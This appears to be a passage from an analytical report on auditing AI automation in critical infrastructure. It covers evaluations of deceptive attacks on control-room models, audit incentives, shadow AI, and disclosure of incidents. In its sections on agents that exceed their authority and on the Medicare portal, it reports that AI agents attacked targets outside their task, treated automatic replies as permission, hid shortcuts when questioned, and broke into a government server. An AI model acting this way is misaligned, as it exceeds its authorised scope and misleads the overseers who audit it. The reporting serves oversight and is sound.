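The study also provides some evidence on whether operators gain from buying different models. Attacks defeated at least one of the four models in about a third of sessions, but never defeated all four in the same session. If the models failed independently at these rates, attacks would defeat at least one in 30% to 40% of sessions, so the result is close to independence. That is encouraging for operators who rely on their neighbours in an emergency. However, the attacks were deceptive messages, and a stuck sensor could still mislead all four models. The models' answers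 also vary between runs, so some of the difference between them may be chance.

Lee and colleagues replayed fixed attacks, some of which their attack software had developed against a particular model. An attacker who adapted to each model might do better. The plant was also a simulation that represented its condition in text and did not model the physics of a real reactor.

### Agents that exceed their authority

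Access controls are based on the assumption that whoever holds a permission will use it for the assigned job. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested that assumption. The institute gave OpenAI's models difficult security challenges in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked parties outside the scope of the task. It switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, and the models could not reach any real system.

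GPT-6 Astra attempted the most serious kind of attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Clearer instructions made these attempts less common. In ten scenarios chosen because they had often produced the behaviour, Astra attempted such an attack in 26 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 49 after AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope.

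Astra's behaviour also varied between runs of the same scenario. AISI ran each of the ten scenarios five times, and 26 runs led to an attack. Since 26 is not a multiple of five, at least one scenario must have led to an attack in some runs and not in others. The simulated surroundings could also vary, so the runs were not strictly identical.

An ordinary audit could have helped here. The agents appeared to have an internet connection that their task did not require, and a CIP-005 auditor asks why each connection exists. Closing the unneeded connection would have removed the opportunity without anyone needing to understand the model. An audit like this would be less useful for an agent that needs an outside connection for its task.

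The approval records would have been misleading. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Each time Astra asked, an automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. An auditor who sampled such a log would find a request followed by a reply, and might record the action as approved. They would need to check who replied and whether that person understood the request.

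Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its behaviour, though they could not say how much. They still consider the results concerning because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

OpenAI got the opposite ranking in its own test of whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct. A utility would choose a different model depending on whether it relied on OpenAI's test or the institute's, and neither test involved running a utility.

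The problem extends across models and companies. The Decoder reported that in another set of AISI tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts that the rules did not allow in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. *ScopeBench* (2026), which used 30 security scenarios, found that models of very similar ability differed significantly in how well they stayed within their instructions, so a more capable model does not necessarily follow its instructions more closely.

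Auditors also cannot rely on interviewing the agent as they would an employee, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to these shortcuts when asked. The logs have to record what the agent did, independently of its own account.

### People who supervise automation

People who approve an AI's actions do catch mistakes, as many operators would point out in response to these results, but how many they catch depends on the person, the task and the display.

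*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a control room, rejecting correct advice could mean refusing a necessary action during an emergency.

Suppose 1% of the voltage agent's 288 daily recommendations are wrong, or about 1,050 a year. A supervisor who accepted 9% of the wrong ones would let about 95 through, and one who accepted 3.9% would let about 41 through, both large improvements on having no supervisor. But the supervisor would have to judge recommendations all day, nearly all of them sound, which is a very different job from taking part in an experiment.

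Experienced staff may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, than most studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. The few that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that detected no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Control-room staff know their equipment and face the consequences of a mistake, so the lower estimates may be more accurate for them.

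The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. If staff can approve a tap change with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the screen encourages approval, and an audit that checks only whether an approval step exists would miss this.

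*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter way to measure automation bias, by counting the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched because of wrong advice. An operator could do this in a training simulator by asking staff to write down their own decision before they see the AI's. But this method would not detect the failure in the stuck-sensor example, because the person's first judgement would also be wrong.

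The cadet and labelling experiments also involved wrong advice that people could see. They did not test whether a supervisor notices when the AI fails to mention a problem, as would usually happen if a detector missed an attack or a maintenance agent postponed an inspection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring jobs have overlooked problems that older automated systems failed to flag.

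### "A human in the loop" as an audit criterion

If a standard required only "a human in the loop", an operator could pass by naming a supervisor, showing the auditor an approval button and producing a log of approvals. The log would be complete even if the supervisor approved all 288 recommendations a day without reading them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes a little further. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is difficult to audit, however, and a training certificate would not show that anyone had rejected a bad recommendation.

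The experiments suggest that it would be more useful to ask whether the supervisor has information that the AI did not use, and whether refusing a recommendation is as easy as approving it. Auditors could also ask how many deliberately wrong recommendations staff caught in drills, and how many correct ones they rejected. They could check the answers without understanding the model.

Neither the cadet study nor the labelling experiment measured how quickly staff can regain control, or whether they keep the skills to do so. Both questions need longer experiments. For the voltage agent, the speed of takeover could decide the outcome. If a person needs 12 minutes to notice a fault, find its cause and take over, an agent that acts every five minutes will send at least two more commands in the meantime. The CIP rules focus on systems that can cause harm within 15 minutes, so a supervisor who took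 12 would have almost no time to spare.

Staff could lose their skills because a reliable agent leaves them little to do. If ten staff used to make the agent's 105,000 yearly decisions by hand, each made about 10,500. If the agent now hands back one decision in 1,000, each person gets about ten a year, probably the difficult ones. Ten is probably too little practice, but this arithmetic doesn't measure how fast people lose the skill or how much practice would preserve it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same staff repeatedly over months, with and without the AI. An operator's claim that a person can take over is an assumption until it has at least timed its staff in unannounced drills, even if the auditor can see the switch that person would use.

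### From the laboratory to a working plant

To estimate an accident rate from the failure rates in these experiments, an operator would also need to know how often the dangerous situation occurs and how often the plant's physical protections fail. Suppose attackers try to deceive an AI control-room team twice a year and succeed 10% of the time. Without other protection, the operator should expect a serious failure about once every five years. A separate relay that stopped all but one in 1,000 of these failures would lengthen the interval to about 5,000 years, provided that the relay, like the limiter, had its own sensor.

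Few of the experiments included that kind of protection. The nuclear simulation ended when a safety function was lost, and Xia's network had no relay to disconnect the solar units, so both could exaggerate the danger to a well-protected plant. The SWaT plant has real pumps and valves, but it is tiny. *SRLR* describes only 11 days of data from it, which is too short a period to train a detector on seasonal changes.

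Laboratory experiments can also make automation look safer than it is. Unlike a simulated supervisor, a real one may be six hours into a night shift with forty alarms on the screen, and a working plant may have old equipment whose behaviour nobody has modelled. Operators can reproduce some of these conditions in a training simulator, but they cannot safely test the worst combinations of them on live equipment.

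## What operators report and what incident records show

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who run Australian infrastructure about how staff use AI day to day, which a simulator cannot show. The researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the UK's AISI funded them. They studied shadow AI, which is AI that staff use without their organisation's approval or assessment, as when an engineer pastes a draft report into a personal ChatGPT account.

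The team spoke to 32 people from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Ten of the organisations supplied water or sewerage services, ten energy and seven communications. Thirteen were public bodies, ten were private companies, and the rest were public-private or not-for-profit. Three of the 27 organisations had 100 employees or fewer, and two had more than 5,000.

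Eighteen of the participants were executives or senior managers, and another seven led digital, data or AI work. Only one worked in security and risk. The team chose senior people because they can see how AI use fits with policies, security controls and legal duties. Senior people are less likely to know how technicians use AI on their phones during a shift, and the researchers accept that the study may have missed some frontline habits.

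### Shadow AI in 26 of 27 organisations

Only one organisation had seen no shadow AI, which it credited to its early and thorough blocking of unapproved tools. Participants from the other 26 described shadow AI as common, and one guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Users included operational staff, developers, managers and administrators with privileged accounts. One participant admitted using shadow AI to prepare a technical report.

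Most of the use was mundane. Staff drafted emails and reports, looked up regulations, summarised spreadsheets, wrote training material and debugged code. In a few organisations, staff had built their own systems in which a language model searches a collection of documents. One participant said that management learned of these systems only when the builders wanted to share them.

People turned to these tools because they were fast, cheap and already on their phones. Approved tools took longer to arrive and cost the organisation money. One participant worked in five-year planning cycles, and another had databases from the 1980s that made it hard to combine information. Many organisations eventually provided an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, which reduced shadow AI but did not end it.

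Staff also uploaded material that their employers would have preferred to keep internal. Participants mentioned engineering drawings, regulatory submissions, internal surveys and, in one case, code that contained personal information. One organisation's data-loss software, which detects sensitive material leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. An alert is not necessarily a leak, so the figure mainly shows how often the software flagged something staff did.

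Several participants thought the risk was small, partly because the uploads contained no customer data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that this is the wrong test for infrastructure. An attacker could learn which valve to close from a drawing of a pumping station, even though the drawing contains no customer data.

### No reported shadow agents

Participants reported no unapproved AI agents and no unapproved AI in safety-critical work, and nothing in the study resembles an agent that adjusts transformers. The participants described people chatting with a language model and then deciding for themselves what to do with the answer.

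This is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the rule of three, if a random sample of 27 organisations contains none with a shadow agent, up to about 11% of all organisations could still have one. The sample was also not random, because the team recruited through professional networks. Leaders could report only the agents they knew about, and if staff can build a document-search system without telling anyone, they can probably build a simple agent too.

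An agent that controlled equipment would be harder to hide because it would need a connection to the operational network, and somebody would have to open a path through the firewalls. An agent in the head office that reads emails and reschedules maintenance would need much less access, so the study is better evidence against shadow agents in the control room than in the planning department.

### AI features that vendors switch on

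An organisation can also acquire AI without any employee looking for it. Participants described vendors who added AI features to software that organisations had approved years earlier. Sometimes the only notice was a line of small print in an update. One participant complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and do not disclose which model is running.

Such a feature can weaken an access rule without breaking it. One participant described an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay. Every user had permission to see the files the AI read, but nobody had combined them before. An auditor who compared the list of permissions with the list of users would find no error.

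Suppose the vendor of a utility's maintenance software adds a feature that uses AI to summarise technicians' notes. The software runs on the business network, so the change does not affect the configuration baseline of the control systems. A summary omits a technician's remark that a voltage sensor is sticking, so the planner who reads it schedules no repair. If an auditor asked the utility to list its AI systems, it could honestly reply that it had none.

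### Assurance erosion

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues draw an "assurance boundary" around the systems, procedures and technical controls that keep an organisation's data and decisions visible to auditors. They identify three ways shadow AI gets outside that boundary.

In boundary bypass, staff send information to an outside service, such as when an engineer uploads a drawing to a public chatbot. A firewall log may show that someone visited the site, but usually not why. If the engineer uses a personal phone, the organisation has no log of the visit.

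The capabilities of approved software expand without being assessed when the vendor adds a feature or staff begin using an old one for a new purpose. The organisation's risk assessment then no longer matches the product in use, even if everyone has followed policy.

The third mechanism is the loss of observability when people bypass governance. Someone with technical skill or special privileges installs a model or connects one to internal data without a review. The system may keep no logs, so investigators could not reconstruct what it read or produced.

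The researchers call the combined effect "assurance erosion". An organisation still has its policies, approvals and certificates, but these describe less and less of how it works, so it can look compliant without having evidence that anyone oversaw the AI.

A water company, for instance, might postpone replacing a main based on a report that an engineer wrote and a manager approved. The engineer had used a chatbot to summarise the inspection records, and the summary included a favourable measurement that was not in them. An auditor would find the report's author, approval and date in the file, but nothing to show that a chatbot had contributed or whether anyone had checked its summary against the records.

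Undocumented phone calls, private spreadsheets and colleagues' memories have always influenced engineering decisions. One participant called shadow AI a new variant of the problem that organisations already had with unapproved IT. An engineer can usually ask a colleague later where a figure came from, but a chatbot may give a different answer the second time. It can also produce a convincing false summary in seconds, so undocumented influences on decisions could become much more common.

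The evidence for assurance erosion is weaker than the evidence for shadow AI itself. Participants described widespread use and sparse records, but the team did not examine any audits to see what they had missed. The team itself inferred some of the risks it lists from gaps in the controls. Only one participant raised the possibility that an insider could deliberately remove data through a chatbot. To test for assurance erosion directly, researchers could take reports that had already passed an audit, ask the people who wrote them whether they had used AI, and count how many could show what they had checked.

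### Blocking and visibility

All the organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, following government advice. A few blocked every unapproved tool, but more preferred to watch what staff did and talk to them about it. Participants feared that a ban would lead staff to use their own devices. Staff can also photograph a screen, which no network filter can stop.

A strict ban on unapproved AI may leave an organisation with little shadow AI, or it may move the use to phones, where the organisation cannot see it. The organisation's own records would look the same in both cases. A list of blocked sites is easy to produce and check, but an auditor could not tell from it which had happened. The organisation with 1,300 alerts in a month at least knows it has a problem, although the number would look bad in an audit file.

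These findings come only from Australia, where the law sets broad duties to manage risk and leaves much of the method to the operator. The NERC CIP rules are more detailed, and American utilities may also separate their office and control networks differently. Still, the causes that participants described, such as free chatbots and slow procurement, are hardly unique to Australia.

### The unknown number of AI-controlled sites

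The study covered general-purpose AI and did not count the predictive models operators have installed in their plants. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite large industry surveys in which most employees say they use generative AI at work, often through personal accounts. These surveys describe office habits and do not measure how many pumps or transformers take commands from a model.

Vendor surveys need particular care because the vendor can benefit from the results. A company that sells software for detecting shadow AI gains customers when its survey finds a lot of it, and a company that sells AI for factories gains customers when its survey suggests that their competitors have already bought some. Both surveys may be right, but an independent count would be more convincing. Survey wording also matters, because "uses AI in operations" could mean a chatbot that drafts shift reports or a model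 that opens valves.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how many sites have given AI real control of equipment. If no AI system caused an outage last year, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly risk per site would be 26% with ten such sites and 0.03% with 10,000.

### The Medicare portal

A well-documented outage caused by an operator's own AI would be the most useful evidence. The CSIRO team observed no major incidents at the 27 organisations it studied, but that is little evidence about the rest of the world. The best-recorded incident available involved an outside company's AI. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

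The case shows how an organisation learns that another party's agent has been in its systems, and what earlier audits had examined. It cannot show how AI automation fails inside a plant, because Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, had not deployed the agent, and no health service stopped.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program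 files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system for aggregated data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contact with three other government websites, including the Institute's, appeared entirely normal. The later account of a failed attempt to get the Institute's non-public data suggests that the government did not yet know everything the agent had done.

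Disclosure took a long time. The table uses Australian dates, so it lists the access as 19 June, although some reports give 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
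| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the access for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that waiting was a mistake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company then wrote to an agency's publicly available address, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily check of that inbox.

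At the inquiry, Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have found the intrusion by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

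### What the audits of each party covered

In June 2024, two years before the breach, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit that found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cybersecurity incidents only partly effective. The agency had monitoring software and a systematic way to rank alerts, but its registers of critical systems and data were incomplete. It had set no timeframes for assessing and escalating alerts or for reporting incidents internally or externally, and it had no documented approach to assessing threats and vulnerabilities.

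Several of ANAO's findings are relevant to what happened in 2026, although ANAO did not write them with AI agents in mind. Services Australia agreed to all ten recommendations that concerned it, including one on reporting timeframes. If it had set those timeframes by September 2026, either they allowed nine days to pass before the prime minister's office heard about the breach, or somebody missed them.

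The audit examined incident management, so it was not designed to find a flaw in a particular website. A penetration test of the portal might have found it. The agent needed no password, Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and the agency's own penetration testers helped confirm the flaw within days of the email. A human intruder could probably have used the same opening. On the government's side, this was mostly an ordinary security problem, and an audit of the agency's own AI would not have helped.

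An auditor at OpenAI would have faced a different problem, because the agent had a legitimate task and did harm in how it pursued it, much like the agents that exceed their scope in AISI's simulations. OpenAI found the access by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. If 1,000 out of two billion runs had involved a break-in, an auditor who drew 25 runs at random would have had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of picking one of them.

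OpenAI began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July. It also brought in three outside researchers to examine the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach. The Medicare access happened in June, so it presumably fell outside their review, and they could have done excellent work without having any reason to mention it.

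OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is searching its records back to November 2025, which costs over US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Few operators could afford a search on that scale, so most would have to rely on the developer to tell them, or on their own logs.

### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

An AI-caused disruption appears in official statistics only if somebody notices it, recognises AI's role, decides that it meets the reporting definition and reports it. The Medicare case nearly failed at the first step because the victim did not notice what had happened.

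AI's role in an incident may be harder to recognise than the disruption itself. If a planner approves a bad maintenance schedule using dates a chatbot suggested, investigators may record a planning error. Only the planner would know about the chatbot, and an organisation that keeps few records of its AI use could not check. Incident statistics would either count the case as human error or omit it.

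Reporting definitions then exclude many incidents. Australian federal agencies must report significant incidents, and any they have to report elsewhere, to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* says that many agencies may have large numbers of minor incidents they consider too small to report. Based on its own monitoring, the directorate warned government organisations of possible malicious activity 223 times in a year. If Services Australia had discovered the agent's visit itself, it could have concluded that viewing some file names on a statistics server was too minor to report.

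The North American grid produces even fewer reports. NERC received only one qualifying report for 2025. Given the confusion over reporting that Sahin and colleagues found, that number probably reflects the definition of a reportable incident, and how utilities interpret it, more than the security of the grid.

A broader American rule is pending under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The rule would require operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors.

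CISA proposed the CIRCIA reporting rule in April 2024. *US* (Poireault, 2026), a feature in Infosecurity Magazine, lists missed deadlines for finishing it in October 2025 and May 2026, and CISA missed another in September 2026. On October 1 the rule went to the White House budget office for its last major review. In *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. Until it does, CIRCIA doesn't require anyone to report anything.

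Even after the rule takes effect, it may leave out the failures most specific to AI. The definition, as quoted by National Law Review, requires an incident to jeopardise information or an information system "without lawful authority". That fits an intruder, but the voltage agent has the utility's permission to move transformer taps. If its mistake disconnected lines, the utility's lawyers could argue that nothing had happened without authority. A regulator could reply that nobody had authorised a dangerous voltage, but the utility would be the first to decide whether to file a report.

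The 72 hours also start only when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Under a rule like this, Services Australia's deadline would have started in September, when it learned of the access or confirmed the flaw, so the agency would not have missed a deadline during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had a duty to report, because the definition covers what happens to a company's own systems and the harm was to someone else's.

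After Reuters revealed another episode involving OpenAI's agents, the company acknowledged that the AI industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

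A rough calculation shows how these losses can add up. Suppose investigators recognise the role of AI in 30% of the disruptions it causes, 30% of those meet the reporting definition, and operators report half of the ones that do. Only 4.5% of the disruptions would reach the statistics. If AI caused 20 disruptions in a year, there would be a 40% chance that none appeared in the official record. These percentages are invented. Nobody has measured the true ones, which could be much higher or lower.

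The argument applies mainly to small and medium-sized failures. Journalists and official investigators would look into a blackout across a large city whether or not any form required it, and if an AI agent had been controlling the voltage, they would probably find out. A year without such a disaster is therefore some evidence of safety, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller problems, such as a pump that fails because a schedule kept postponing its inspection, or a near miss that a relay stops before any customer notices.

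## How commercial incentives shape automation and its audits

An operator may know how an AI system could fail and keep it anyway, because other people would bear most of the damage. For example, a hypothetical water company saves $2 million a year by giving part of its control room's work to an AI system. The system adds a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do $500 million of damage, mostly through illness and lost business in the town. The company would bear $50 million of that in repairs, compensation and lost revenue.

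### The operator's decision

| Per year | Water company | Society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss | 1% × $50 million = $0.5 million | 1% × $500 million = $5 million |
| Expected result | Gain of $1.5 million | Loss of $3 million |

The table counts the whole saving as a gain to society. This assumption favors automation, since some of the former staff may not find equally good work. Automation may look even better to the managers who make the decision than to the company. A manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of leaving before any failure, with credit for five years of savings.

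Suppose the regulator fines the company if an auditor discovers the danger. The fine changes the company's decision only if the fine times the yearly chance of detection exceeds $1.5 million. At a 10% chance, the fine must exceed $15 million. If auditors come only once every three years, the company collects three years of gains between visits, so the fine times the chance of detection per audit must exceed $4.5 million. If no rule covers the AI's decisions, as with the voltage agent under NERC CIP, the chance of a fine is zero, so a larger fine wouldn't change the company's decision.

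An accurate audit report with no penalty attached would not change the decision either. The company gains on average as long as the yearly chance of failure is below 4%, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million. Society loses on average once the chance exceeds 0.4%. If the chance is between 0.4% and 4%, the company can know the exact risk and still prefer to take it.

The auditor can often ask for something less drastic than abandoning the system. Suppose an independent limiter costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance of failure to 0.1%. With the limiter, the company expects to gain $950,000 a year and society $500,000, so both are better off than without the AI. The company would still expect to earn $550,000 more a year by skipping the limiter, but an expected annual fine of just over that amount would make the limiter the more profitable choice. That fine is little more than a third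 of what it would take to stop the automation altogether.

### Fines and who pays them

In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million fine for a power company that it declined to name, citing security concerns. E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* cited sources who identified the company as Duke Energy, and reported that the equipment involved served more than 7 million customers. The fine was more than triple the previous record of $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*.

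A $10 million fine would deter the water company if the chance of detection were above 15% per year, or above 45% per audit with audits every three years. A $2.7 million fine, the old record, would require a 56% chance of detection each year. With audits every three years, it would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

These comparisons make the penalty for a single violation look larger than it is, because Duke's fine covered 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each. That is roughly one nineteenth of what the water company stands to gain in a year. The average probably understates the penalty for the worst violations, since SecurityWeek reports that 13 were serious and the vast majority moderate or medium. Still, an operator with one dangerous AI system and otherwise good security would be unlikely to receive a fine as large as Duke's.

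Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to CIO Dive. Detection therefore depends heavily on what operators disclose. Staff can report a missed patch because a rule makes it a violation, but they have no violation to report when an AI agent makes poor decisions that break no rule.

Fines are also uncommon. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* counts more than 800 reported cases of noncompliance with just five CIP standards that year. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026), a consultancy's review of NERC enforcement, finds that most issues still end without a financial penalty. It also finds that penalties are rising, but its trend data cover operations and planning standards, not cybersecurity. In a recent settlement that gives an idea of the usual scale, Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 for violating reliability standards, according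 to RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6*. Security violations can account for much of what regulators collect. In 2025, CIP cases made up 83% of the penalties companies paid under Alberta's reliability standards, according to Alberta MSA's *MSA Compliance Review 2025*.

Regulators can do more than impose fines. Duke's settlement also required it to fix ongoing violations, and an order to switch off the AI would cost the water company $1.5 million a year. But such an order takes away only future gains, so a company that expects nothing worse has little reason not to run the system until an auditor objects.

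The incentive also weakens if the company can pass the fine on to its customers. In 2007 Midwest ISO, a non-profit that runs a regional grid, asked to recover any reliability fines from the customers it held responsible or, failing that, from all of them. FERC refused. FERC's *Order Providing Guidance on Recovery of Reliability Penalty Costs* (2008) acknowledges that such organisations may lack the reserves to pay, but argues that automatic recovery would give them too little reason to comply. The organisations must instead apply case by case, and FERC considers what caused the violation and whether the applicant had a sound compliance programme. FERC (2023) restated this reasoning when PJM, another regional grid operator, asked to recover a penalty. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves PJM Cost Recovery for NERC Penalty* reports that FERC has since allowed PJM to charge ratepayers for a $140,000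 fine.

That guidance covers non-profit grid operators. At an investor-owned utility, shareholders normally pay the fine, but different rules determine who gets the savings and who bears the damage. American state regulators typically set prices that cover a utility's reasonable costs plus a return on its investments, and the utility keeps what it saves between price reviews. If the water company's next review is three years away, it keeps $6 million, and customers then get the saving through lower bills. The company still bears its share of the risk after the review, but it has already let the staff go, and bringing them back may cost more than leaving the AI in place. Because utilities often earn a return on equipment but not on wages, they may also favour automation even when it is no cheaper than staff.

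Regulators may let a utility recover the cost of an accident too, unless they find it acted imprudently. If the water company could recover $40 million of its $50 million, its expected loss would fall from $500,000 a year to $100,000, and the expected fine needed to deter the company would rise to $1.9 million. The company might offer its clean security audit as evidence of prudence, although the auditor never examined the model.

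### The generator business case

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional business case in which an operator considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The agencies treat commercial aims and safety differently, listing the criteria for success separately from the safety and security requirements.

| Success metrics | Safety and security requirements |
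|---|---|
| 25% less downtime | Protection for stored and transmitted data, with a log of access and changes |
| 15% lower maintenance costs | No more than 80% of network bandwidth |
| 10% better overall equipment effectiveness | Rare false alarms, with enough context for staff to act on them |

A requirement can be stronger than a metric because the operator has to meet it no matter how much money the system saves. But here every metric has a numerical target, while the only number in the requirements is for network traffic. An auditor could check the bandwidth in minutes, but the requirements don't define "rare" false alarms, which could mean one a month or one a day.

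The agencies name only one risk in the example, which is replacing equipment too early. They don't mention the opposite mistake, in which the model classifies a generator as healthy shortly before it fails. They do call for reliable failure detection, but they don't specify how many failures the model may miss.

A model that misses failures can still look successful at first. Suppose a generator would normally have a serious failure once in 20 years, and the operator doubles that rate by cutting maintenance on the model's advice. The first year still has a 90% chance of passing without one. Maintenance costs fall, the generator spends less time out of service for inspections, and the project meets its targets.

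The agencies' general advice is better than their example. They tell operators to weigh safety, security and complexity along with cost, and to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. But the example lists only the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment owners as key stakeholders, so an operator who copied it would not consult safety specialists, security specialists or customers.

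Adding a metric for the number of developing faults that the model missed would correct much of this. Technicians would have to keep inspecting some generators that the model classifies as healthy. Those inspections would use up part of the 15% saving, so a manager whose bonus depends on maintenance costs has a reason to leave the metric out.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

A company that wants to keep profitable automation would prefer a lenient auditor, and in certification it can choose one. Even if every certification body is honest, clients will tend to move to the more lenient ones, and the strict ones will lose business until they relax their standards or leave the market. An auditor also risks losing next year's fee by writing a damaging report.

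Concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, since a certificate from a body that passes everyone should eventually become worthless. But the people who rely on a certificate rarely see the evidence behind it, so they may take years to find out that the auditor was lenient.

The conflict can affect ISO 27001 certificates, products certified under IEC 62443, and any test of an AI model that its vendor commissions.

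### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been hiring private auditors, who measured emissions on three visits a year and reported them to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

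Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, in which each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, regardless of what they reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks: 52,500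 rupees for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result near the end of the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
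|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading would pass without looking suspiciously low. Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of particulate readings above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it.

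The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain all of the improvement.

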